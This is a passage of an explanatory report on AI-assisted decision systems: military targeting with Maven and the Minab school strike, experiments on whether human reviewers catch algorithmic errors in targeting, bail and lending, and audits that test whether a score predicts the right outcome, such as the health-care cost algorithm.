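The timing doesn't distinguish between these explanations. About nine months of the "before" period came after Trump's decision, so comparing the two periods doesn't isolate the effect of the new rules. It doesn't isolate Maven's effect either, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi accepts that the figures can't establish what AI contributed. They are evidence against the claim that Maven made the campaign in Somalia safer for civilians overall, although civilian deaths might have risen even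 more without it.

Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism examined 884 air operations by the US and its partners in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia. The investigation linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*.

The military's own records would be a poor test of the software because they may omit the errors that matter most. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document showing that Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two of them credible. The document and a former special operations commander also suggested that the command might count every man of military age killed in a strike as a combatant. Under that practice, a system that flagged men at random would appear to be almost always right.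 According to AFP's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019), Amnesty International found in 2019 that at least 14 civilians had died in five strikes, while the military insisted it had killed none.

### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), for which the Los Angeles Times interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They said two Tomahawk missiles struck the school and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

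Other counts are higher. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and in March Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* put the toll at more than 175 students and staff. UN experts attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to the Minab strike and another strike combined. They say 22 people died in the other strike, which would leave at least 156 for Minab. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that nobody has produced a final count.

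The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty show that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had its own website.

The US targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged a note about them in a tool that was not connected to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

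Before the war, planners loaded the site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Preparing lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours. With Maven they did much of that work in several minutes, the officials said. Nobody from the military's civilian-harm team, which the Pentagon had cut back sharply, reviewed the site. US doctrine also includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, and it isn't clear whether anyone did it.

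Accounts differ on what AI contributed. In March, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* who said that the compound would have been on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that people had missed the changes. The officials who spoke after the internal investigation agreed about the database but added that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

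Claude's role is even less clear. Palantir had built Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, into the platform. Military Times reported that it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications, while Albergotti said it summarised documents. Nobody has shown publicly whether Claude processed the Minab entry, or whether a model, a fixed rule or a planner moved the site up the list. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* correctly says that the reporting doesn't show an AI system independently deciding to attack a school.

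The first official findings came from a UN fact-finding mission, which reported on 17 September that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the US had carried out the attack and that the attack was a war crime. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's view that the US acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The State Department rejected the report, which isn't legally binding.

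The mission also said that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials in the Los Angeles Times report didn't mention this. Both accounts could be true if planners received a report about a commander and linked it to a building that their database described as military. But if the report about the commander was the main reason for the attack, the old database entry matters less and the failure to verify new intelligence matters more.

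The Pentagon's report could resolve this. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that it had been nearly complete for months, but they haven't released it. By October, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November the Pentagon had still not given a cause, the Russian news site 72news.ru reported in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying an article in The Atlantic.

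### Whether Minab was a case of the wrong objective

The evidence in the Minab case points first to bad data, although the case is often cited as an example of AI pursuing the wrong goal. If one database entry had been corrected, planners would almost certainly have removed the school from the list, with no change to what Maven was built to do. Military experts told Albergotti the same thing. The wrong classification also came from people, and there is no sign that a model misclassified images of the playground as a naval base.

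A second cause was that people misused the output. Staff who believed that Maven checked the intelligence had less reason to check it themselves, and automation bias may have made this worse. They seem to have relied on Maven for a judgement that nobody had assigned to it, which differs slightly from the usual case, where a person accepts a machine's judgement over contrary evidence.

Central Command's objective was to strike a very large number of targets very quickly, and the Pentagon later reported its progress mainly in numbers, such as 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks. An analyst who removes a school from the target list lowers that count. This pressure may explain why nobody rechecked the entry, but it can't explain why the entry was wrong, since the database had been out of date for years before anyone planned the attack.

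Palantir's response suggests that the software's design also mattered. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence on each target for reasons to disqualify it, according to a person familiar with the work. Before then, the platform was good at assembling a case for an attack, but staff had only assumed that it also looked for reasons not to attack. The addition changes the system's purpose. It is unknown whether the new function would have caught the Minab error, particularly if it can't read notes in unconnected tools.

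If the officers' accounts are accurate, Lavender is a stronger example of a wrong objective. Updating the data on a rescue worker's calls and contacts would not have removed him from the list, because the "operative" label itself included people like him.

### The case that AI can protect civilians

People make targeting errors without software too. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after a misidentification, and the Minab entry was wrong because people had failed to update it. The strongest argument for using AI is that computers are good at catching some of these kinds of errors. Comparing two satellite images for new walls is tedious for an analyst with thousands of sites to cover, but software can do it for every site every week. An internet search would also have turned up the Minab school.

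Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski developed this argument in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a study for the US research organisation CNA. They proposed tools that would warn operators when civilians enter an area, when a scene has changed since the last assessment, or when a building carries a protected symbol such as a red cross. These tools search directly for civilians, so their objective is much closer to the goal of avoiding civilian harm than matching a known target is. A false positive also does less harm, because it delays an attack on a military site instead of causing one on a home.

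The US military already had some of this technology before Minab. Albergotti reports that reviewers normally check targets in the last day or two before a strike and can request a computer comparison of old and new images if they notice an anomaly. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. This arrangement is weak because the software runs only after a reviewer becomes suspicious, and reviewers with an outdated file had little reason to be.

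Speed can protect civilians too, if staff spend the time they save on checking. Suppose a team has 100 hours to prepare a list, and each target takes 50 minutes to prepare and 10 minutes to check. The team can handle 100 targets. Software then cuts the preparation time to 5 minutes. With the same software, at the same accuracy, the team can either spend 55 minutes checking each of 100 targets or keep to 10-minute checks and produce 400. If one in every 50 candidates is a civilian site and a 10-minute check catches half of these sites, the original list of 100 contains one undetected civilian site and the list of 400 contains four.

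There is very little evidence that any of this has reduced civilian deaths. A defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, but offered no figures. The person familiar with Palantir's new checks said they had already caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many or whether any were civilian sites. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers despite some horrific ones. Outsiders can test that claim about cars by comparing crashes per mile. To test a similar claim about strikes, they would need to know which strikes used AI, what rules applied and who died.

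*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Use on that scale makes the missing figures hard to excuse. If the Pentagon has kept records of the targets that Maven led staff to reject, it could publish at least the totals. These would be the first real evidence for the Pentagon's claim.

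## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors

Courts, lenders and armed forces often answer worries about automated systems by saying that a person has to approve the result. This assumes that the person will notice when the system is wrong. The economists Dobbie and Yang write that the hope is for a human decision-maker to add private information and correct the algorithm's inaccurate predictions. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted that human approval is enough to ensure control over military AI.

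A reviewer may need to notice any of three problems:

- A random error affects a single case by chance, as when a typing mistake gives a first offender someone else's criminal record.
- A systematic error pushes many cases in the same direction, as when a score overstates everyone's risk in a quiet county.
- A wrong target variable makes a score accurate about the wrong thing, such as arrest instead of crime.

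A reviewer who reads one file carefully may spot a random error, but usually needs many cases with known outcomes to spot a systematic one. Even with those outcomes, the reviewer may never discover that the target variable is wrong, because the records also measure the wrong thing.

Catching errors helps only if the reviewer leaves most correct decisions alone. Suppose software gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right. A reviewer catches half of the 10 errors but also overturns a tenth of the correct decisions. That leaves 5 old errors and adds 9 new ones, so 14 decisions are wrong instead of 10. If all errors are equally bad, she helps only if she is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. A reviewer who falls short of that ratio could still be worth having in targeting, where wrongly cancelling a strike usually does less harm than wrongly approving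 one.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to advice in a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer each. In most of those ten rounds, after answering, they received advice supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct.

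Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI are overconfident about what it can do.

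These figures measure deference rather than error, because a participant who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Most participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they were unlikely to be good at checking someone else's work.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The comparison group was 702 people from the original sample aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the comparison group 9 percent.

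Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which its advice was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the others. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove this, and the comparison group had taken the test three years before the cadets.

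Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, which they treat as a sign of distrust. This figure is probably too high. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so 45 percent would mean that participants rejected nearly all of its correct advice. The count most likely includes people whose first answer matched the advice and who had no reason to switch.

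### Risk scores for bail and loans

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran a series of experiments on risk scores with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. *Disparate Interactions* describes the first experiment, which dealt with pretrial release. In response to the scores, participants raised their predictions of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones.

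The next experiment, reported in Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, added lending. It used a pretrial score built from the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released, about 30 percent of whom had missed court or been rearrested. A second score used data from a lending company. Participants predicted how likely each defendant or borrower was to cause a problem, and had a financial incentive to give their honest estimate. Some of them saw the score before predicting.

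Almost every way of presenting the score made people's predictions more accurate. But participants couldn't judge their own accuracy or the score's, and they didn't rely on the score more when it performed better. Green and Chen also cite earlier experiments in which people who saw an algorithm's advice still predicted less accurately, on average, than the algorithm alone.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports the largest experiment in the series, which had 2,140 participants and tested decisions as well as predictions. The experiment examined whether seeing a score changes how much weight people give to risk. If two people both think a defendant has a 40 percent chance of missing court or being rearrested, but the one who saw a score is more likely to detain him, the score has changed how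 she balances that risk against his liberty.

Seeing a risk score changed how participants weighed risk. In the pretrial cases, they reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. The other cases involved government home-improvement loans, which are meant to help people on low incomes as well as to be repaid. Participants who saw a score became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, and the amount of aid fell by 8.3 percent. They didn't seem to realise that their thinking had shifted, according to Government Technology, a news outlet for public officials.

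The effects are modest, but they give reason to doubt that reviewers will protect goals that a score leaves out. A score that omits liberty or the needs of poor households may also lead reviewers to give these goals less weight.

### The Dane County trial

Experiments with real judges are rare. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly selected the bail hearings at which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment. The tool scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Kosuke Imai and colleagues published the first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues later studied the same experiment in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

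The random selection partly solves the selective labels problem. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 defendants would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows that number, but it should be about the same with and without the tool. If the judge gives signature bonds to 560 of these people with the tool and 550 without it, then 10 fewer people per 1,000 defendants face unnecessary cash bail with the tool, whatever the true total is.

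The interim data cover 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of those in the trial. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 24 percent of cases when the judge saw the recommendation and 30 percent when the judge didn't. The tool therefore had some influence, but it didn't significantly reduce the share of wrong decisions, meaning cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble or signature bonds for people who didn't. The judge also didn't become noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

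Following the tool automatically would have been worse, because it recommended cash bail for too many people who didn't need it. The comparison depends on how bad unnecessary bail is relative to the harm it is meant to prevent. The judge was the better choice if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent crime. At lower ratios the data were inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same information to Llama 3, an open language model, and it also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge imposed it.

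Having a judge make the final decision thus protected defendants from a tool that was systematically too harsh, but the judge may not have noticed the harshness. The judge was more lenient than the tool in 21 percent of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 17 percent after seeing it. A judge who already makes good decisions can overrule a bad tool without detecting its errors.

The result also differs from field data in which most bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The algorithms, courts and judges were different, so both findings could be right. In Dane County, the same judge heard cases with and without the tool, and may have applied lessons from it to the cases without it. That would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

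A newer randomised trial in Utah uses the same tool, and *Triage Score* (2026) develops a method for evaluating and improving the tool with the trial's data. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Noticing a wrong target variable

None of these experiments tested whether reviewers notice that a system is predicting the wrong thing.

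| Experiment | Reviewers | Random errors | Systematic errors | Wrong target variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identification | 9,000 adults, later 236 cadets | Yes | No | No |
| Predictions about bail and loans | Online participants | Yes | Partly: whether people adjusted to how well the score performed | No |
| Decisions about bail and loans | 2,140 online participants | No | No | No, but it tested whether a score reduces attention to other goals |
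| Dane County trial | A judge | Yes, using recorded outcomes | Partly: the tool was too harsh overall | No |

Many other studies have the same gap. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments, nearly all of which treated the recorded label as the truth. One task was counting jellybeans in a jar, which anyone can check, unlike the number of crimes that went unseen. They found no experiment up to 2022 that separated justified doubts about a score's target from a general dislike of algorithms.

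Workers sometimes notice that a score predicts the wrong thing. Guerdan and colleagues cite studies of deployed systems, including some in child welfare, in which staff seemed to rely too little on a score for this reason. Managers who can't tell good reasons for doubt from bad ones may press staff to follow a flawed model.

Researchers could test whether reviewers can detect a wrong target variable in a simulation where the true offenders are known. The simulation could use the earlier example of Northside and Southside, where people offend equally often but police catch twice the share of offenders in Northside. Reviewers could read files that mention how heavily police patrol each district, with half given a score trained on arrests and half a score trained on offences. If they can detect the problem, reviewers given the arrest score should lower the risk estimates for Northside residents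 and raise them for Southside residents, while those given the offence score should not.

### What makes review better or worse

Reviewers need information that the software didn't use. In the harder aircraft rounds, the picture completely hid one of the three identifying features, so participants sometimes had no way to check the advice. A parole board member who reads only the file used to calculate the score has much the same problem, but could learn something new by talking to the prisoner or calling a former employer. At Minab, a reviewer could have caught the mistake with a recent satellite image, but not by rechecking the outdated database entry.

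Reviewers need time to check a system's advice, though extra time helps only if they have something to check. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both hidden features and time pressure, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time. One officer described 20-second reviews for Lavender, which would leave little time for checking, but Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such short reviews are probably incorrect.

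A highly accurate system can be harder to review than a mediocre one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If software is wrong once in 200 cases, a reviewer may go days without seeing an error and stop looking. An institution could add test cases with known errors to keep reviewers alert and measure how many of those errors they catch.

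Feedback helps reviewers learn, but if the score's target variable is wrong, feedback based on that variable can make their judgments worse. A reviewer who lowers Northside scores to allow for heavier policing there would see arrest figures that seem to prove her wrong, and she might learn to trust the score.

Reviewers probably do better if they reach their own view before they see the score. In *To trust or to think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that making people think before accepting AI advice can reduce overreliance. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs encouraged users to verify results independently, while poorly designed explanations could increase misplaced trust. But people who have committed to an answer may stick to it even when contrary advice is right.

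Reviewers also need a practical way to disagree. If a loan officer must write a report to overrule the software but can agree with one click, she will probably agree too often. Military procedures can have the same effect. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence systems misidentified aircraft and three people died, partly because established practice favoured the automated settings. Wrongly overruling a system can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

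### The argument over human-oversight rules

Many policies require a person to oversee a government algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that these policies can do harm because people are generally unable to do the oversight assigned to them. The promise of oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the decision. Green wants agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using it at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval.

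One reply is that these failures result from poor design. An untrained person with ten seconds and no feedback will review badly, but that is weak evidence of how a trained reviewer with good information would perform. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians, and the Dane County judge made fewer unnecessary bail decisions than the tool would have. Green and Chen themselves cite evidence that experts can override some wrong predictions in practice.

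Both sides want evidence that oversight works, but they differ on what should happen when there is none. A rule that requires only a human signature lets an agency go ahead, while Green's proposal would make it wait. Green has the better case, because the burden of testing reviewers beforehand is small compared with the harm of a wrongful detention or strike. Dane County also shows why it isn't enough for a reviewer to do better than the tool. The judge outperformed the tool but did about as well without it, so the review made the tool less harmful without making it useful.

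If an agency tests its reviewers' accuracy against arrests, they can pass by agreeing with a score that predicts arrests. Even a well-run test of this kind can't justify relying on them to notice that arrest is the wrong thing to predict.

### From the laboratory to real decisions

Most participants in these experiments had never decided a bail case or approved a strike, but Green and Chen give reasons to expect professionals to behave similarly. Judges show many of the same cognitive and racial biases as laypeople, and financial professionals are even more prone to some effects of framing and fear of loss. There is also evidence that experts use algorithmic forecasts less effectively than laypeople do.

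Parole board members could be better or worse at catching errors than the participants in these experiments. They have a longer file and can question the prisoner, but they also face political pressure and wait years for feedback. The results about how people weigh risk probably apply best to parole hearings, since board members also have to balance safety against liberty. The exact percentages probably don't apply, because the participants had no career or reputation at stake.

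The aircraft experiments are further from the work of a targeting cell, the team that selects and checks targets. Participants judged each aircraft before they saw any advice, while a targeting officer often starts with a recommendation. The advice was also wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would tolerate, and people tend to be less vigilant when errors are rare. Both differences suggest that real officers could be more prone to automation bias than the cadets were. But officers could also be less prone to it, because they work in teams and because, as Horowitz and Kahn note, people tend to trust algorithms less when the stakes are higher. The experiments didn't test whether people miss threats or civilians that the software doesn't flag.

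Green and Chen recommend running experiments before a government adopts a system, first with laypeople and then with experts. An army could do this in a training exercise by adding schools and clinics, wrongly labelled as military sites, to a realistic target list. It could then vary how much time and information officers have for each target and count how many of the mislabelled sites they approve.

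## Audits that test the objective itself

Most audits of risk scores, including the yearly revalidations of PATTERN, compare predictions with the recorded outcome. They can show that a score is inaccurate, or less accurate for one group than for another. But an agency can't discover that arrest is the wrong thing to predict by checking its reviewers or its software against arrest records. To learn whether the designers chose the right outcome, auditors need separate evidence about the goal.

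The score trained on arrests in Northside and Southside would pass the first kind of audit because it is perfectly calibrated to arrests. An auditor with reliable data on offending would find that people in Southside, where police catch a smaller share of offenders, are twice as likely to offend as people in Northside with the same score.

Trying to fix a score using only the recorded outcome can make it less fair. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) point out in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* that when the recorded outcome is a biased proxy, fitting a separate model for each group can introduce unfairness on the true outcome. In the two districts, for example, including where people lived made the model's arrest predictions more accurate but gave equally risky people different scores.

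### The health-care algorithm

The best-known audit of an objective comes from US health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

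The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm was trained to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year, which it did well. At the median score, that care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so an audit of accuracy would have found almost no racial bias.

The researchers then compared the health of patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off at which patients automatically qualified for consideration, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

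Measuring cost and measuring health led to different results because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients can still struggle to reach a doctor or take time off work, and Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. An accurate forecast of spending therefore makes Black patients look healthier than they are, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input.

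Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the disparity by simulating swaps. If a white patient just above the cut-off had fewer chronic conditions than a Black patient just below it, they exchanged the two. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

A retrained algorithm would not necessarily produce that share, because the swaps used patients' actual conditions, which an algorithm has to predict, and only replaced white patients with Black ones. To test other targets, the team trained three new models in the same way, each on a different outcome. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model scored highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

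| Target variable | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5 percent | 10.5 percent | 14.1 percent |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2 percent | 13.0 percent | 21.0 percent |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 percent | 14.8 percent | 26.7 percent |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it was trained to predict, but the differences in accuracy were modest compared with the near doubling of the share of Black patients. A hospital that checked only accuracy might have thought the choice of target hardly mattered.

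The manufacturer repeated the audit on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, keeping the same data and training method. This cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but their review corrected very little of this. Of the people enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2 percent. This is some of the best evidence on whether people notice a wrong target variable, because none of the experiments on human reviewers tested that. It isn't conclusive, because administrative rules also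 affected who could enrol.

### Five steps for other systems

Auditors can apply the same method elsewhere:

1. State the goal in plain words, without mentioning the data.
2. Find a second measure of the goal that doesn't share the target variable's faults.
3. Compare people from different groups who have equal scores, using the second measure.
4. Train models on alternative targets and see how the decisions change.
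5. Repeat the comparison once the system is in use, and again whenever the software or the population changes.

The second step is the hardest because the new measure can be biased too. Mhasawade and colleagues work out what auditors can conclude from the measure if it is a consequence of the true outcome, as a diagnosis is of illness, and the link between the two is the same for everyone. Under those assumptions, if the measure differs between groups at equal scores, so does the true outcome. The score may still be unfair when the measure doesn't differ, because a noisy measure can hide a real gap.

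In the health-care audit, the count of chronic conditions came from diagnoses, which people get only if they see a doctor. If Black patients' illnesses were more likely to go undiagnosed, the count understated the disparity. The laboratory results were a useful check because they measured illness more directly.

Suppose the goal of mortgage lending is that families can afford their loans and keep their homes, while the model predicts missed payments within two years. A good second measure would be whether families with equal scores still had their homes ten years later, and a lender could train another model on that outcome. Missed payments come before the loss of a home, so families with equal scores who miss payments equally often will also lose their homes equally often, provided that missed payments are equally likely to lead to that loss for everyone. That may well be false, since some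 families have savings or relatives who can help them catch up.

The audit doesn't work for people the lender refused, because they have no mortgage to follow. Auditors can partly fill that gap with these people's records on other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did. Loan files also don't show which families kept up their payments by going without heating, so auditors would have to ask borrowers.

**Parole.** To measure crime instead of arrests, auditors could survey released prisoners in confidence or, for violent crimes, use victims' descriptions of their attackers. Reconviction is easier to obtain but is a poor second measure because it shares many of arrest's faults. Surveys and victims' descriptions are better but imperfect, since people may lie about their crimes and auditors can rarely match a description to one prisoner's score. Drug crime is probably the best place to start because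 surveys have already found large differences in enforcement.

The other half of a parole board's goal is to release prisoners fairly, and there is less evidence on whether boards do this. Auditors would need to know how prisoners who were refused parole would have behaved if released. They can follow those who leave when their sentences end, but by then the prisoners are older and may have changed.

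In military targeting, the second measure has to come from sources other than the intelligence behind the score, such as site visits, hospital records and interviews with survivors. Auditors could then check whether, among people with the same score, the share who were really fighters differs by occupation or district. Armies seldom gather this evidence, and even less of it exists for people who were flagged but not attacked.

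An army could partly test its targeting objective by having a separate team investigate a random sample of flagged people before any strike, without seeing the scores. The team would need its own sources, which the people who checked Lavender's list may not have had.

### Testing for an outcome that a score should not predict

Even without a second measure of the goal, auditors can check whether a score mainly predicts something else. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, by the statistician Amanda Coston, turns this into a formal test. The auditor names at least one permitted outcome, such as re-arrest, and one impermissible outcome, such as being under 25. A parole score may be allowed to use age, but it would be of little use if it only picked out young people.

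The auditor first converts the score into a calibrated probability for each outcome, using cases set aside for the purpose, and then calculates the squared error of each probability for every person. If someone has a 60 percent chance of re-arrest and police do arrest him, the squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. If the same score implies a 25 percent chance of being under 25 and he is 40, the squared error on age is 0.25², or about 0.06. The score passes if its errors are larger overall on the impermissible outcome than on the permitted one, by more than chance would explain. Any other result is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

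When there are several permitted outcomes, the auditor ranks all the outcomes for each person by how well the model predicts them. Coston did this for a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and earlier grades. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which ranked last of the four outcomes for 46 percent of students, but failed for race, which ranked first for 91 percent.

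COMPAS didn't pass for age or race. It came very close for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 when passing required 0.025 or lower.

The test has a flaw that makes some of these results look worse than they are. In the law school data, 93 percent of students are white. Suppose a score contained no information about anything. After calibration, it would give every student a 93 percent chance of being white, with an average squared error of:

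0.93 × 0.07 = 0.065

The same useless score would give everyone a 50 percent chance of above-median grades, with an average error of 0.25. It would therefore seem to predict race far better than grades, even though it predicts neither. Calibration doesn't fix this, because lopsided outcomes are easier to guess. The COMPAS result for age has the same weakness, since well under half of the defendants were under 25.

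The AUC offers a check because it doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. For the law school model, the AUC is 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, so the warning about race is justified. For COMPAS, it is 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. COMPAS scores are about as closely related to age and race as to re-arrest. That is worrying, but young people are arrested more often, so any score that predicts re-arrest will be related to age.

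Passing the test has limited meaning too. Coston notes that a score could pass because it predicts re-arrest better than race, even if re-arrest is a poor measure of crime. The COMPAS data also leave out defendants who were detained and had no opportunity to reoffend.

A corrected version of the test might suit military targeting, because it doesn't require waiting for a later outcome. An army could take equal numbers of confirmed fighters, known rescue workers and other civilians, none of them from the training data, and check whether the score separates rescue workers from the other civilians as well as it separates fighters from those same civilians. If so, the result would suggest that the score was detecting ties to the local government instead of membership of an armed group. The army would still need a list of fighters confirmed by other means.

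### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models can be about equally accurate and still approve different people, so a lender may be able to reduce a gap in approvals between groups with little loss of accuracy. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) outlines how lenders look for such models. Sharma works for Upstart, the online lender, so this is a vendor's account, though Sharma states that it doesn't describe Upstart's own practice.

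Lenders start with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. If a lender approves 45 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants, the ratio is 0.75. The lender then builds alternative models and compares their ratios and accuracy. One technique, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict each applicant's race from what the first has learned, and trains the first to make that prediction harder. Another technique adjusts the scores after training. Mortgage lenders collect applicants' race for their HMDA reports, but many other lenders don't know it and estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds error.

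In Coston's law school study, adversarial debiasing cut the correlation between the model's predictions and race from 0.39 to 0.10. It also cut the predictions' correlation with first-year grades from 0.22 to 0.16, and with passing the bar exam from 0.29 to 0.14. The new model still didn't pass the test for race, though the flaw in the test makes that result hard to interpret.

The health-care researchers nearly doubled the Black share of the top group by changing the target, with a fairly small loss of accuracy. Mortgage lenders may gain less from a search that keeps the same target and data, since Blattner and Nelson found that giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training made little difference. Lenders would probably do better to include new targets and new kinds of data in the search.

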